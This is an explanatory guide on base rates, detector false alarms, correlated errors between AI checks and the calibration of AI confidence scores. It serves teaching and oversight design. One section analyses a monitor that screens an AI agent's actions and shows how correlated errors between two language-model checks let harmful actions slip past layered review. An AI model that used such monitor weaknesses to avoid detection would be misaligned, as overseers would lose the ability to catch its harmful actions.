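The false alarm rate also differs between groups of writers. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on human-written essays. The detectors almost never flagged the 88 essays by American eighth-graders, but on average they flagged 61% of the 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. At that false alarm rate, if 1% of such essays were AI-written, only about 1.5% of flags would be right. Those detectors date from 2023, and Schnell describes a later study by Jiang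 and colleagues in which detectors built for one particular exam showed no such bias. But an instructor with many non-native writers in a class still needs to do a separate calculation for them, using the false alarm rate for that group.

Some detectors give a score such as "98% AI-generated" instead of a flag. Schnell points out that this could be a probability, a share of sentences or a ranking against other texts. Even if it is a probability, it holds only for the base rate used to calibrate it. Suppose the maker calibrated the score on a collection in which half the essays were AI-written. In a class where 1% of essays are AI-written, but which are otherwise similar to those in the collection, the same score would mean about a 33% chance that an essay was AI-written.

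### Finding the base rate

The most direct method is to have people check a random sample of all cases, including those the detector did not flag. This takes a lot of work when real cases are rare. If 1 in 10,000 cases is real, a sample of 1,000 will contain none about nine times out of ten.

It is also possible to work backwards from the share of cases that a detector flags. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 to AI models that grade other models' outputs:

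base rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

If the essay detector flags 14% of essays, the estimated share written with AI is (14 − 5) ÷ (95 − 5), or 10%. The detector would flag 5% of essays even if nobody had used AI, so only the excess over 5% is evidence that anyone did.

When cases are rare, the flagged rate exceeds the false alarm rate by too little to give a reliable estimate. At a base rate of 1%, the essay detector flags 5.9% of essays. If its false alarm rate in this class is 5.9% instead of 5%, the correct estimate is that no one used AI. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a project that used an AI model to find mentions of pregnancy in police crash reports, warns that the corrected count becomes meaningless at a base rate near 1 in 1,000. The project applied the formula only to reports selected by an initial screening, about 78% of which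 were real cases. The two error rates should also be measured on the same kind of sample as the cases being counted. According to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), an AI labeller may make more of its mistakes on risky, widely seen posts, so error rates measured on a convenient test set can be wrong for the platform as a whole.

A detector that never raises an alert gives no information about the base rate. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a food-ordering assistant whose automatic quality gate flagged none of 100 test conversations, although human reviewers found 23 distinct defects in them. The gate could fail a conversation only if the assistant crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. An AI judge also scored the conversations and noted suspected bugs in 125 of a set of 220, but the developers had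 not connected its scores to the gate. An operator who saw only the gate's results could not have known whether the assistant was faultless or the gate was missing its defects.

### A monitor for an AI agent

An AI agent carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands or sending emails. A monitor is a program that checks those actions and flags suspicious ones. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful, and its monitor has a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 0.5%. The monitor flags 9 of the 10 harmful actions and about 500 of the 99,990 harmless ones, so only 9 of the 509 flags, or 1.8%, are real. This predictive value is far lower than the essay detector's 16%, even though the monitor's false alarm rate is a tenth of the detector's, because harmful actions are 100 times rarer than AI-written essays were in the first column.

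Suppose a second check examines the 509 flagged actions. It detects 80% of harmful actions, raises false alarms on 2% of harmless ones, and makes its mistakes independently of the monitor. On average, it flags 7.2 of the 9 harmful actions and 10 of the 500 harmless ones, so about 42% of the actions flagged by both are harmful (7.2 out of 17.2).

The odds that one of the agent's actions is harmful start at 10 to 99,990. The monitor's likelihood ratio is 90 ÷ 0.5 = 180, and the second check's is 80 ÷ 2 = 40.

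10 × 180 × 40 = 72,000, so the odds are 72,000 to 99,990

As a probability, that is 72,000 ÷ 171,990, again about 42%. Students in the trial by Schulz and colleagues did better with odds than with counts after two tests. Odds also make a third check easy to add, since it takes only one more multiplication. But counts show the workload, which here is 509 actions for the second check and 17 for whoever comes after it. A course can teach both with the same example.

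The second check also misses some of the harmful actions that the first one flagged, so only 7.2 of the original 10 are flagged by both. If the office instead reviewed every action that either check flagged, it would catch 9.8 of the 10, but it would have to run the second check on all 100,000 actions and review about 2,490 false alarms.

### Two checks that fail together

The 42% holds only if the two checks are independent. Suppose both are language models that tend to flag harmless commands that delete temporary files. Many of the monitor's 500 false alarms will then be such commands, and the second check will flag most of them too. Its false alarm rate is still 2% across all actions, but much higher among those the monitor has flagged. At worst, it flags all 500 again, and the predictive value is no better than with the monitor alone.

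Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checks are wrong together. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ (0 if they are unrelated), then

rate of shared errors = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

For false alarm rates of 0.5% and 2%, the first term is 0.0001, which gives the 10 shared false alarms above. The second term quickly becomes larger than the first. The table assumes that the second check still catches 80% of the harmful actions the monitor flagged.

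| Correlation between false alarms | Harmless actions both flag | Predictive value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 42% |
| 0.1 | 109 | 6% |
| 0.25 | 257 | 3% |
| 0.5 (about the highest possible) | 500 | 1% |

A correlation of 0.25 is realistic for language models. Gorbett and colleagues found this average when pairs of models judged the same false claims, but the correlation could be lower or higher between monitors of agents.

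The essay detectors that Liang and colleagues tested had the same problem. All seven flagged the same 18 of 91 human-written TOEFL essays as AI-generated. If their errors had been independent, all seven would have agreed on only about three. The 18 essays had especially predictable wording, which several early detectors treated as a sign of AI. So agreement among several detectors gives an instructor much less evidence than it seems to.

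Adding more models helps little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or was neutral towards it. They were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and right on 90.9% of those, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Kohli calculates that the nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones.

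Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that models from the same developer made more similar errors, which supports the common advice to choose models from different developers. More accurate models also made more similar errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested the advice with classifiers that read truth judgements from a model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing different model families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that rate rose slightly. It is safer to measure the overlap directly by running both checks on the same known harmless actions and counting how many both flag.

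A human reviewer's check may rely on the same evidence as the AI's output. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's probabilities. They treated the AI's prediction and their own reading as independent, though both came partly from the same image. They also gave the AI too little weight. On average, seeing the AI's predictions did not improve their diagnoses, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Before combining two opinions, an operator should ask what evidence the second adds to the first.

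### When to act on a flag

Most of the monitor's flags are false, but that alone is no reason to ignore them. Let C be the cost of a needless intervention, M the cost of a miss, and p the chance that a flagged action is harmful. Intervening wastes C whenever the action is harmless, so its average cost is (1 − p) × C. Letting the action through has an average cost of p × M. Intervening is better when

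p × M > (1 − p) × C

which rearranges to

p > C ÷ (C + M)

If a needless review carries a loss of 1 and a miss a loss of 200, the threshold for review is 1 ÷ 201, or about 0.5%. A flag that is right 1.8% of the time is well above that, so it deserves review. The counts lead to the same answer, since reviewing all 509 flags loses 500 units on harmless actions, while ignoring them loses 9 × 200, or 1,800. Agarwal and colleagues state the rule more simply in odds, as acting when the odds of harm exceed C ÷ M, the loss from a needless review divided by the loss from a miss. Here the odds are 9 to 500, which is above the threshold of 1 to 200.

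Each response has its own threshold. If needlessly stopping the agent until a manager approves the action costs 20, the threshold for stopping it is 20 ÷ 220, or 9%. A flag from the monitor alone justifies only a review, but flags from both independent checks justify a stop. In the essay example, an instructor who thinks a false accusation is 20 times as bad as letting an AI-written essay pass would need the chance that the essay is AI-written to be above 95.2% before accusing a student. After a flag from the detector, that chance is still just below 95.2%, even when half the class uses AI. Asking the student to talk through a draft has a lower threshold because it does much less harm if the suspicion is wrong.

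The same rule shows whether a second check saves work. If the checks are independent, the second one clears about 492 of the monitor's flags, of which 1.8 (0.4%) are harmful actions. That is just under the threshold, so nobody needs to review them. If the checks have a correlation of 0.25, the second one clears only about 245 flags, and 1.8 (0.7%) are still harmful. That is above the threshold, so reviewers should look at those as well. An office that wrongly assumed independence would skip flags it should review.

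The rule assumes that a review always catches the harm. If reviewers recognise only half of the harmful actions they see, each review prevents half as much damage on average, and the threshold doubles to about 1%. False alarms can also do more harm than taking up reviewers' time. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey about an AI tool that looks for bleeding in the brain, 20 of 65 radiologists said that frequent false alerts made them second-guess their decisions. Putting a number on such harm is a value judgement, and an organisation should make it once, in advance, instead of leaving it to each operator at each alert.

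### How people read the error rates of AI systems

People who study machine learning make the same mistake as the physicians in the older experiments. Mike and Hazzan (2022), in *Base rate neglect in computer science education*, asked learners in introductory courses about an algorithm that detects every photo of a lion but also flags 5% of photos without one. One photo in 1,000 shows a lion, so a flagged photo has about a 2% chance of showing one. Of the 98 learners, who chose from a list of answers, 39% chose the correct one and 32% chose 95%.

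In a second round, 153 other learners answered the lion question and a version about diseased tomato bushes, with "5 out of 100" instead of 5%.

| Share correct | Lions, first round | Lions, second round | Tomatoes, second round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing and engineering undergraduates | 39% | 62% | 69% |
| Social science and humanities researchers | 62% | 51% | 65% |
| High school computer science teachers | 19% | 26% | 24% |
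| All | 39% | 50% | 58% |

The gain from 50% to 58% is much smaller than the average gain of 20 points from using counts in earlier research. One likely reason is that the tomato question does not use natural frequencies, since its "5 out of 100" refers to healthy bushes and its "1 out of 1,000" to all bushes. The multiple-choice format also let people guess. The teachers' result is the most worrying because students learn the subject from them.

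Mike and Hazzan now give both questions to students before the lesson on measuring an algorithm's performance. The students discover their mistake first, then learn to set out right and wrong classifications in a table. This order seems sensible, though the study did not test whether it improves learning.

An AI can also change people's beliefs about the base rate. In an experiment by von Felten and colleagues, 46 participants read that colds were extremely common and that dengue was very rare in Europe. Before seeing any advice, they chose dengue less often than the common cold, as they should have, but they chose influenza about as often as the cold, so their base rate neglect was only partial at the start. Advice from a model trained mostly on dengue cases doubled the odds that they would choose dengue over a cold. Over 60 patients, they also increasingly chose dengue before they saw that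 model's advice, whereas with the balanced model they chose it less often over time.

Participants distrusted the skewed model but still picked up its bias about which diseases are common. When a participant was wrong at first and the skewed model was right, the participant switched only 12% of the time, compared with 55% for the balanced model. However, the fictitious patients came from data with equal numbers of each disease, so choosing dengue often was less of a mistake in the experiment than it would be in a European clinic.

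### Printing the error rates next to the score

Some AI tools give radiologists a suspicion score for each image. *Is a score enough?* (Bernstein, van Assen and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing two error rates next to the score. The false discovery rate is the share of images with that score or higher that are normal, so it is 100% minus the predictive value. The false omission rate is the share of images with a lower score that show disease. A hospital would calculate both by running the AI on its own past cases, so the figures reflect the local base rate.

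Chung, Bernstein and colleagues (2025), in *A universal translator for AI scores*, calculated how many alerts were real for an open-source breast cancer program, using 130,712 mammograms, 907 of them positive. With the threshold at the low end of the scale, 99.3% of flagged mammograms were false alarms. At the high end, 61% were. A radiologist who didn't know this could easily take a near-maximum score to mean that cancer was almost certain, when the chance was about 39%.

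Teaching should make the reference class of these figures explicit. In an example from Bernstein and colleagues, scores of 0.2 or higher on a scale from 0 to 1 have a false discovery rate of 98%, so 2% of the images with those scores show cancer. That 2% is an average over all images scoring 0.2 or higher, including the most suspicious ones. If higher scores do mean higher risk, an image that scores exactly 0.2 has a less than 2% chance of showing cancer.

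Bernstein and colleagues expect the error rates to make radiologists more consistent and to reduce false positives. They had not run the trial they describe, in which the same radiologists would read the same images twice, about a month apart, once with the error rates and once without. In the closest published experiment, people acting as jurors saw such rates. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reports the results in *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* Two groups, of 652 and 682 people, read about a radiologist whom a patient or family was suing over a missed brain bleed or cancer.

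| What the jurors read about the AI | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: cancer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI involved | 56% | 65% |
| AI found the abnormality | 73% | 79% |
| AI found it, and half of its alerts are false | 49% | 73% |
| AI missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| AI missed it too, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34% | 56% |

The error rates affected the jurors' verdicts, at least in the brain bleed case. But the experiment included no radiologists, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), and judging someone else's mistake is a different task from reading a scan. Many jurors seem to have taken "half of its alerts are false" as a reason to excuse ignoring the AI, even though a 50% chance of a brain bleed is far above any sensible threshold for looking again. Radiologists could likewise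 take it as a reason to ignore the AI unless the display also shows the threshold for acting.

### When the base rate is unknown or changes

An operator often has only a rough idea of the base rate. The best approach then is to repeat the sum for several plausible values and see whether the decision changes. For the monitor, with costs of 1 and 200, the results are:

| Harmful actions per 100,000 | Real flags | All flags | Predictive value | Review the flags? |
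| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9 | 501 | 0.2% | No |
| 10 | 9 | 509 | 1.8% | Yes |
| 100 | 90 | 590 | 15% | Yes |
| 1,000 | 900 | 1,395 | 65% | Yes |

The predictive value varies widely with the base rate, but whether flags are worth reviewing changes at only one point. A flag multiplies the odds of harm by 180, and a review is worthwhile when the resulting odds exceed 1 to 200. The odds before the flag must therefore be higher than 1 to 36,000, or about 3 harmful actions per 100,000. An operator who is confident that the true rate is between 10 and 1,000 per 100,000 can review the flags without a more precise estimate. If the plausible range includes 3 per 100,000, a better estimate is worth getting.

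Learners can practise this by answering with a range and a decision, such as "between 2% and 65% of these flags are real, and we should review them either way", because a single figure like 1.8% looks more certain than the base rate behind it. None of the experiments described here tested this way of teaching, so the case for it rests on the arithmetic.

Base rates also change. Students use AI more in the week before a deadline, and an agent with new permissions has new ways to do damage. The operator can detect some changes by reviewing the flags. Nearly all of the monitor's flags are false alarms, so if the total goes from 509 to 1,000 while the number of real ones stays at 9, the false alarm rate has probably risen. If the total barely changes but only 1 flag turns out to be real, either harmful actions have become rarer or the monitor is missing more of them. The operator can't tell which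 from the flags alone, so someone has to check a sample of the actions the monitor didn't flag.

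## Checking whether stated confidence matches accuracy

A caseworker who sees "90% confident" beside an AI assistant's answer should take it to mean that about 90 of 100 such answers are right. If only 80 are right, she will accept twice as many wrong answers as she expects, even though she has understood the number correctly. Teaching can't prevent this, because she can't detect the error from the score alone, and learning what 90% means may make her more willing to act on it. Someone has to compare the scores with outcomes before the course is designed. The result determines whether staff should learn to read the scores as they stand, read corrected ones or ignore them.

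### Where a language model's confidence comes from

Suppliers can produce a confidence score for a language model in many ways. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) tested 27 methods for medical consultations. Ten used the probabilities that the model assigns to its words, 13 used agreement among repeated answers, and four asked the model to state its confidence.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A developer can combine the probabilities of the tokens in an answer into one score. But that score reflects how probable the exact wording is, and the same answer can be worded in different ways, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", as Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*.

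The score also depends on the text that comes before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) collected answers from five open models on four sets of questions, then measured the token probabilities of those same answers after different prompts. When the prompt was the question alone, the average score was 15%, and a right answer outscored a wrong one 57% of the time. With the prompt that had produced the answers, those figures were 73% and 76%.

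The way a model is set up can change how many of its answers go to human reviewers. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy: what AI assurance needs to establish in public services*, had GPT-4o sort 1,200 parliamentary questions by policy topic, using eight reasonable set-ups. Accuracy was between 68% and 70% in all of them, but a rule that sent every answer with a confidence score below 0.99 to a person would have flagged 0.9% of answers under one set-up and 41% under another. One reason is that when the model wrote out reasoning first, the software sometimes read the probability of a token that came before the final answer.

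The simplest method is to ask the model for a percentage. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested models from six companies on 41 financial questions, asking each question three times and providing a folder of documents to search. When the folder held only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave a confidence of 90% or above for all 123 answers. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, but only 83% of the answers were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 gave a wider range of scores, and the answers in its top confidence band averaged 94.5% confidence and were right 94.8% of the time. The test was small, and its automatic grader marked some right answers as wrong, so the gap between GPT-5.6-sol's confidence and accuracy may be smaller than measured. Small models can be worse. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that models with 3 to 9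 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

The third method is to ask the same question many times and use how often the answers agree as the confidence score. If 40 of 50 answers are the same, the score is 80%. Nakkiran and colleagues found that these scores closely matched accuracy for base models, which have only learned to predict text. The scores no longer reliably matched accuracy after developers trained the models further with reinforcement learning to follow instructions, as they do for most commercial assistants.

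*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) shows that a model can answer consistently and still be wrong. In 77% of cases involving graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and in 48% of those cases the answer was wrong. GPT-4.1 is an old model, but newer models that reason before answering may have the same problem. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared the same models with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. Agreement is a sign of accuracy only if a model's mistakes vary, and reasoning seems to make them vary less.

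None of the three methods is reliable enough to use unchecked. The same check works for all of them because it requires only the scores and a record of which answers were right.

### Measuring calibration

Suppose someone has checked 1,000 of the assistant's answers and grouped them by the confidence on the screen.

| Displayed confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Displayed confidence is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
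| 90% | 400 | 320 | 80% | 10 points too high |
| 70% | 300 | 210 | 70% | correct |
| 50% | 300 | 165 | 55% | 5 points too low |
| All | 1,000 | 695 | 69.5% | |

A reliability diagram plots these figures, with displayed confidence along the bottom and accuracy up the side. A diagonal line from the bottom left corner to the top right marks perfect calibration. The point for the 90% answers is below the line, which means those answers were less accurate than their displayed confidence. The point for the 70% answers is on the line, and the point for the 50% answers is slightly above it. The three points rise less steeply than the diagonal, so the scores overstate how much the answers differ in accuracy. Displayed confidence rises 40 points from the 50% answers to the 90% answers, but accuracy rises only 25.

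The expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the share of answers in each band:

0.4 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.055

On average, the displayed confidence is 5.5 points off. The largest gap is in the 90% band, where the caseworker is most likely to accept an answer unchecked, but the average doesn't show this. The average also depends on how the analyst draws the bands. If all 1,000 answers were in a single band, the average confidence would be 72% and the accuracy 69.5%, for an ECE of only 0.025, because the answers with too little confidence would partly cancel out those with too much. A buyer should therefore ask for the whole table.

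### Good calibration can be useless

Suppose the supplier now displays 69.5% beside each of the 1,000 answers. Since 69.5% of them are right, the system is perfectly calibrated on these answers and its ECE is zero. But if the caseworker has time to check only 300 answers, she can't use the score to choose which ones. A random 300 would contain about 92 of the 305 wrong answers. With the original scores, she could check the 300 answers marked 50% and find 135 wrong ones.

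The difference is in discrimination. A randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one 63% of the time with the original scores, compared with 50% with the constant score, counting ties as half. Technical reports call this measure AUROC.

A badly calibrated score can also be useful. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose open mathematical conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, then attempt them. After an audit, 87 conjectures remained.

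| Stated chance of success | Conjectures | Settled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 (5%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 (5%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 (18%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 (38%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 |

The model's estimates implied about 54 successes, but it had 9. Its ECE was 0.513, about nine times the caseworker's 0.055. Its discrimination was better, though, at 71% compared with 63% in her example. It settled 4 of the 17 conjectures it had given at least a 75% chance, and only 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could sensibly use its estimates to decide which conjectures to try first, but not to predict how many attempts would succeed.

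### The Brier score

The Brier score measures calibration and discrimination together. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. At 90% confidence, the squared difference is 0.01 for a right answer and 0.81 for a wrong one. The caseworker's 1,000 answers score 0.206. Stating 69.5% confidence for every answer scores 0.212, which is worse despite being perfectly calibrated.

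When all answers in a band have the same confidence, the score splits exactly into three parts:

Brier score = calibration part − discrimination part + remainder

The calibration part is the average squared gap between each band's confidence and its accuracy:

0.4 × 0.10² + 0.3 × 0² + 0.3 × 0.05² = 0.00475

The discrimination part is the average squared gap between each band's accuracy and the overall accuracy of 69.5%:

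0.4 × 0.105² + 0.3 × 0.005² + 0.3 × 0.145² = 0.01073

The remainder depends only on overall accuracy and is 0.695 × 0.305 = 0.21198. Together these give 0.00475 − 0.01073 + 0.21198 = 0.206.

On the conjectures, the model's Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by assigning 50% every time. Under the same split, miscalibration accounts for about 0.27 of the 0.351.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, used the Brier score to compare 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Random guessing at a stated 25% would score 0.1875. The best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, but five of the 15 did worse than random guessing, and the worst scored 0.367. All these models have newer successors, so a buyer should take the spread between models as a warning rather than use the ranking.

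A more accurate model can also get a better score without having more informative confidence. Suppose two systems display 100% confidence beside every answer, and one is right 90% of the time and the other 70%. Their ECEs are 0.10 and 0.30, but neither system's confidence helps users decide which answers to check. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, suggest comparing two models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong. With this method, the model that had looked better calibrated often lost its lead.

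### Correcting the scores

Recalibration replaces each score with the past accuracy of answers with that score. To do this, the developer needs held-out data, which are checked answers that weren't used to train the model. Based on the caseworker's table, the developer would display 80% when the system produces 90%, leave 70% unchanged, and display 55% when the system produces 50%.

| | Original scores | Always 69.5% | Recalibrated scores |
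| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ECE | 0.055 | 0 | 0 |
| Discrimination (AUROC) | 63% | 50% | 63% |
| Brier score | 0.206 | 0.212 | 0.201 |

The recalibrated scores have an ECE of zero because the correction came from these same answers. The developer must test the correction on another set of checked answers to find out whether it works.

Real scores take many values, so developers usually fit a curve or a staircase to them. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with only two numbers to estimate, so it needs relatively few checked answers. Isotonic regression fits a staircase that never goes down, which can follow irregular patterns but needs more data. Neither method can add information that the scores lack. For example, relabelling all of GPT-5.6-sol's 123 answers in Sánchez's test as 83% would fix their calibration but wouldn't help anyone choose which to check.

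### Why good calibration may not last

Calibration describes a model's accuracy on a particular set of cases. Of the 300 answers at 70% in the caseworker's table, 200 could be about employed applicants, with 160 right, and 100 about self-employed applicants, with 50 right. The model would then be 80% accurate for the first group, 50% for the second, and 70% across both. In an office where most applicants are self-employed, a stated confidence of 70% would be too high, even though the model had not changed.

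Small changes in the input can widen the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) describes a correction that was fitted on ordinary text and then applied to the same text in capital letters. The capitals cut the model's accuracy from 68% to 50% and raised its calibration error from 0.170 to 0.260. The old correction reduced the error to 0.169, while a new one fitted on the capitalized text reduced it to 0.116. A correction can carry over in part, but it is worth refitting whenever the source of the inputs changes.

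Larger changes can make a score unusable until someone corrects it. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) tested a signal meant to show when an AI system has seen enough of a video to answer a question. Its calibration error was between 0.10 and 0.14 on familiar material and 0.81 on an outside benchmark. On that benchmark, the signal was right 14% of the time with the old threshold and 87% of the time with a threshold chosen for the benchmark. The signal still contained useful information, but the developers needed labelled cases from the new setting to recover it.

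Sometimes the ranking fails too. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) studied software that finds names in financial text. One model's confidence had a discrimination of 92% on familiar documents, but only 63% on news and 62% on tweets. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) found a discrimination of about 50% on biomedical questions that were much harder than usual. Recalibration can't fix that, because the scores no longer separate right answers from wrong ones.

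### What miscalibrated scores do to people

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle alone, saw an AI's answer labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own. The AI solved half the puzzles, whereas people working alone in a pilot study solved about 26%. When the label matched the answer (high confidence on a right answer or low confidence on a wrong one), the advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points. When the label was misleading, accuracy rose by only 2 points. People accepted wrong answers labelled high confidence and rejected right ones labelled low confidence.

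The researchers call these two conditions "calibrated" and "miscalibrated", but even a well-calibrated system gives some wrong answers with high confidence. Every participant also saw both kinds of label, on different puzzles in a fixed order. The experiment therefore shows how strongly people follow a confidence label, but not how much better they would do with a well-calibrated system than a badly calibrated one.

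In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) compared AI systems that differed in confidence but not in accuracy. Participants identified American cities from photographs with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. In the first experiment, nobody told the 126 participants whether the confidence scores were accurate. In the second, another 126 people read at the start that their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and received feedback on ten practice photographs.

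| Average confidence | Told? | Noticed the miscalibration | Adopted the AI's advice | Gain in accuracy (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% (too low) | No | 29% | 40% | 6.5 |
| 70% (correct) | No | – | 57% | 11.9 |
| 80% (too high) | No | 26% | 70% | 7.2 |
| 60% (too low) | Yes | 76% | 45% | 7.0 |
| 70% (correct) | Yes | – | 59% | 12.5 |
| 80% (too high) | Yes | 74% | 46% | 8.0 |

An average error of 10 points cut the AI's benefit by roughly 40%, and most people didn't notice the error. The warning and feedback helped them notice it but did not significantly improve their results. People with the overconfident AI went from following its advice too often to following it too rarely. They also trusted its answers less, although the answers were as accurate as before and more accurate than those of people working alone, who got 65% right.

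The feedback included the AI's overall accuracy, so participants could have worked out roughly how far off the scores were. Li and colleagues suggest that people instead judged the AI as they would a colleague, taking overconfidence for arrogance and underconfidence for a lack of skill, and trusted it less for both. *Learning to Trust* (2026) found that people can learn to correct for a biased score with more practice and feedback, but many operators rarely find out whether an answer was right. In both experiments, people gained most from the AI whose scores were accurate to begin with. Organisations that can recalibrate the scores should do so before working on warnings.

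### What to ask the supplier

A buyer should first ask which cases the supplier used to calibrate the score. The benefits office needs figures for applications like its own, and separate figures for any large group whose cases differ, such as the self-employed. Calibration on a standard benchmark is weak evidence that the score is well calibrated for the office's own applicants.

The date matters because an update to the model can change the scores. A new prompt can also change them, as Kim and Kang's results show. The supplier should have repeated the check after the latest change to either, and should say what would trigger the next check.

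The buyer also needs the number of answers in each band. If 80% of 400 answers are right, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. With 20 answers it is about 18 points, so a band labelled 90% could look well calibrated by luck. People often accept answers in the top band without checking them, and in the test on conjectures that band contained a single case. If the supplier can't provide these counts, the office can produce them by checking a few hundred of its own past answers and filling in the same table.

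## Showing confidence to the person who decides

Suppose the benefits office has checked its assistant's scores against outcomes and found that answers scored 80% are right 80% of the time. The office still has to choose what to show on the caseworker's screen, and it has at least six options.

| Display | What the caseworker sees |
| --- | --- |
| No score | Eligible |
| Percentage | Eligible, 80% confident |
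| Count | Eligible. Of 100 answers with this score, 80 are right |
| Words | Probably eligible |
| Set of answers | Eligible, or eligible at a reduced rate |
| Band tied to an action | Eligible. Check income before accepting |

### No score

People tend to overestimate an AI's accuracy when a screen shows only its answer, although such a screen needs no explaining. In a lie-detection experiment described in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), some participants received an AI's advice without learning how accurate it was. They overestimated the accuracy of the low-quality and medium-quality versions and were about right only for the best one. The more accurate they thought the AI was, the more often they switched to its answer. Hiding an assistant's scores is therefore riskiest for an office whose assistant is weak.

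The office could also hide the advice itself. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) analyses a procedure in which a person and an AI each answer a yes-or-no question separately, and a second person decides only if they disagree. If each person is right with probability h, the AI is right with probability a, and their mistakes are independent, the procedure is right with probability

h × a + h × (1 − a) × h + (1 − h) × a × h

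If people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, having a second person settle disagreements gives the right answer in 82.6% of cases. If the first person instead sees the AI's answer and makes the final decision alone, switching to it in 60% of the cases where only the AI is right and 40% of those where only she is right, the result is 78.8%. Showing her the advice would be better only if she could tell good advice from bad more reliably than a second person could answer the question. But the office would need that second person in 38% of cases.

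### A percentage

The best evidence that untrained people can use a percentage comes from experiments with weather forecasts. In a study published in 2012, the psychologists Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc asked people to play the manager of a road maintenance company. Each night, they could pay $1,000 to salt the roads or risk a $6,000 penalty if the roads froze, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was above about 17%. Everyone saw a forecast of the overnight low. Those who also saw the probability of freezing made better decisions, both on nights when salting was worthwhile and on nights when it wasn't. They also trusted the forecast more. When the forecasts became less accurate, people who saw only the temperature grew reluctant to act, and seeing the probability reduced this reluctance.

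Grounds and Joslyn found in 2018 that only people with extremely low numeracy failed to benefit from the probability, and that no group did worse with it. This is more encouraging than the results on predictive values, where most people fail even when given counts. One reason is that the forecaster had already done the calculation, so the players only had to compare one number with the cost of acting.

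Percentages have helped less when people receive AI advice. Confidence scores did help people in the experiment by Li and Steyvers, but the participants saw the correct answer after every trial. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* describes two studies without that feedback, in which the AI was right on 60% of the questions. In the first, 100 students solved visual puzzles. Those who saw the AI's probability for each possible answer were right 60.5% of the time, not significantly more often than those who saw only its chosen answer. In the second, 80 students answered law school admission questions and were right 47.0% of the time with the probabilities and 48.5% with the answer alone. The AI in the second study often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, so the probabilities were a poor guide to which answers to reject.

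The trivia tournament in *AI, Take the Wheel* had the same problem. When the human players and an AI disagreed, using the AI's confidence to choose between their answers would have been little better than guessing. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI answered carbon with 93% confidence and another correctly answered nitrogen with 87%, so anyone who chose the more confident answer would have been wrong. Scores from two systems are comparable only if both are well calibrated.

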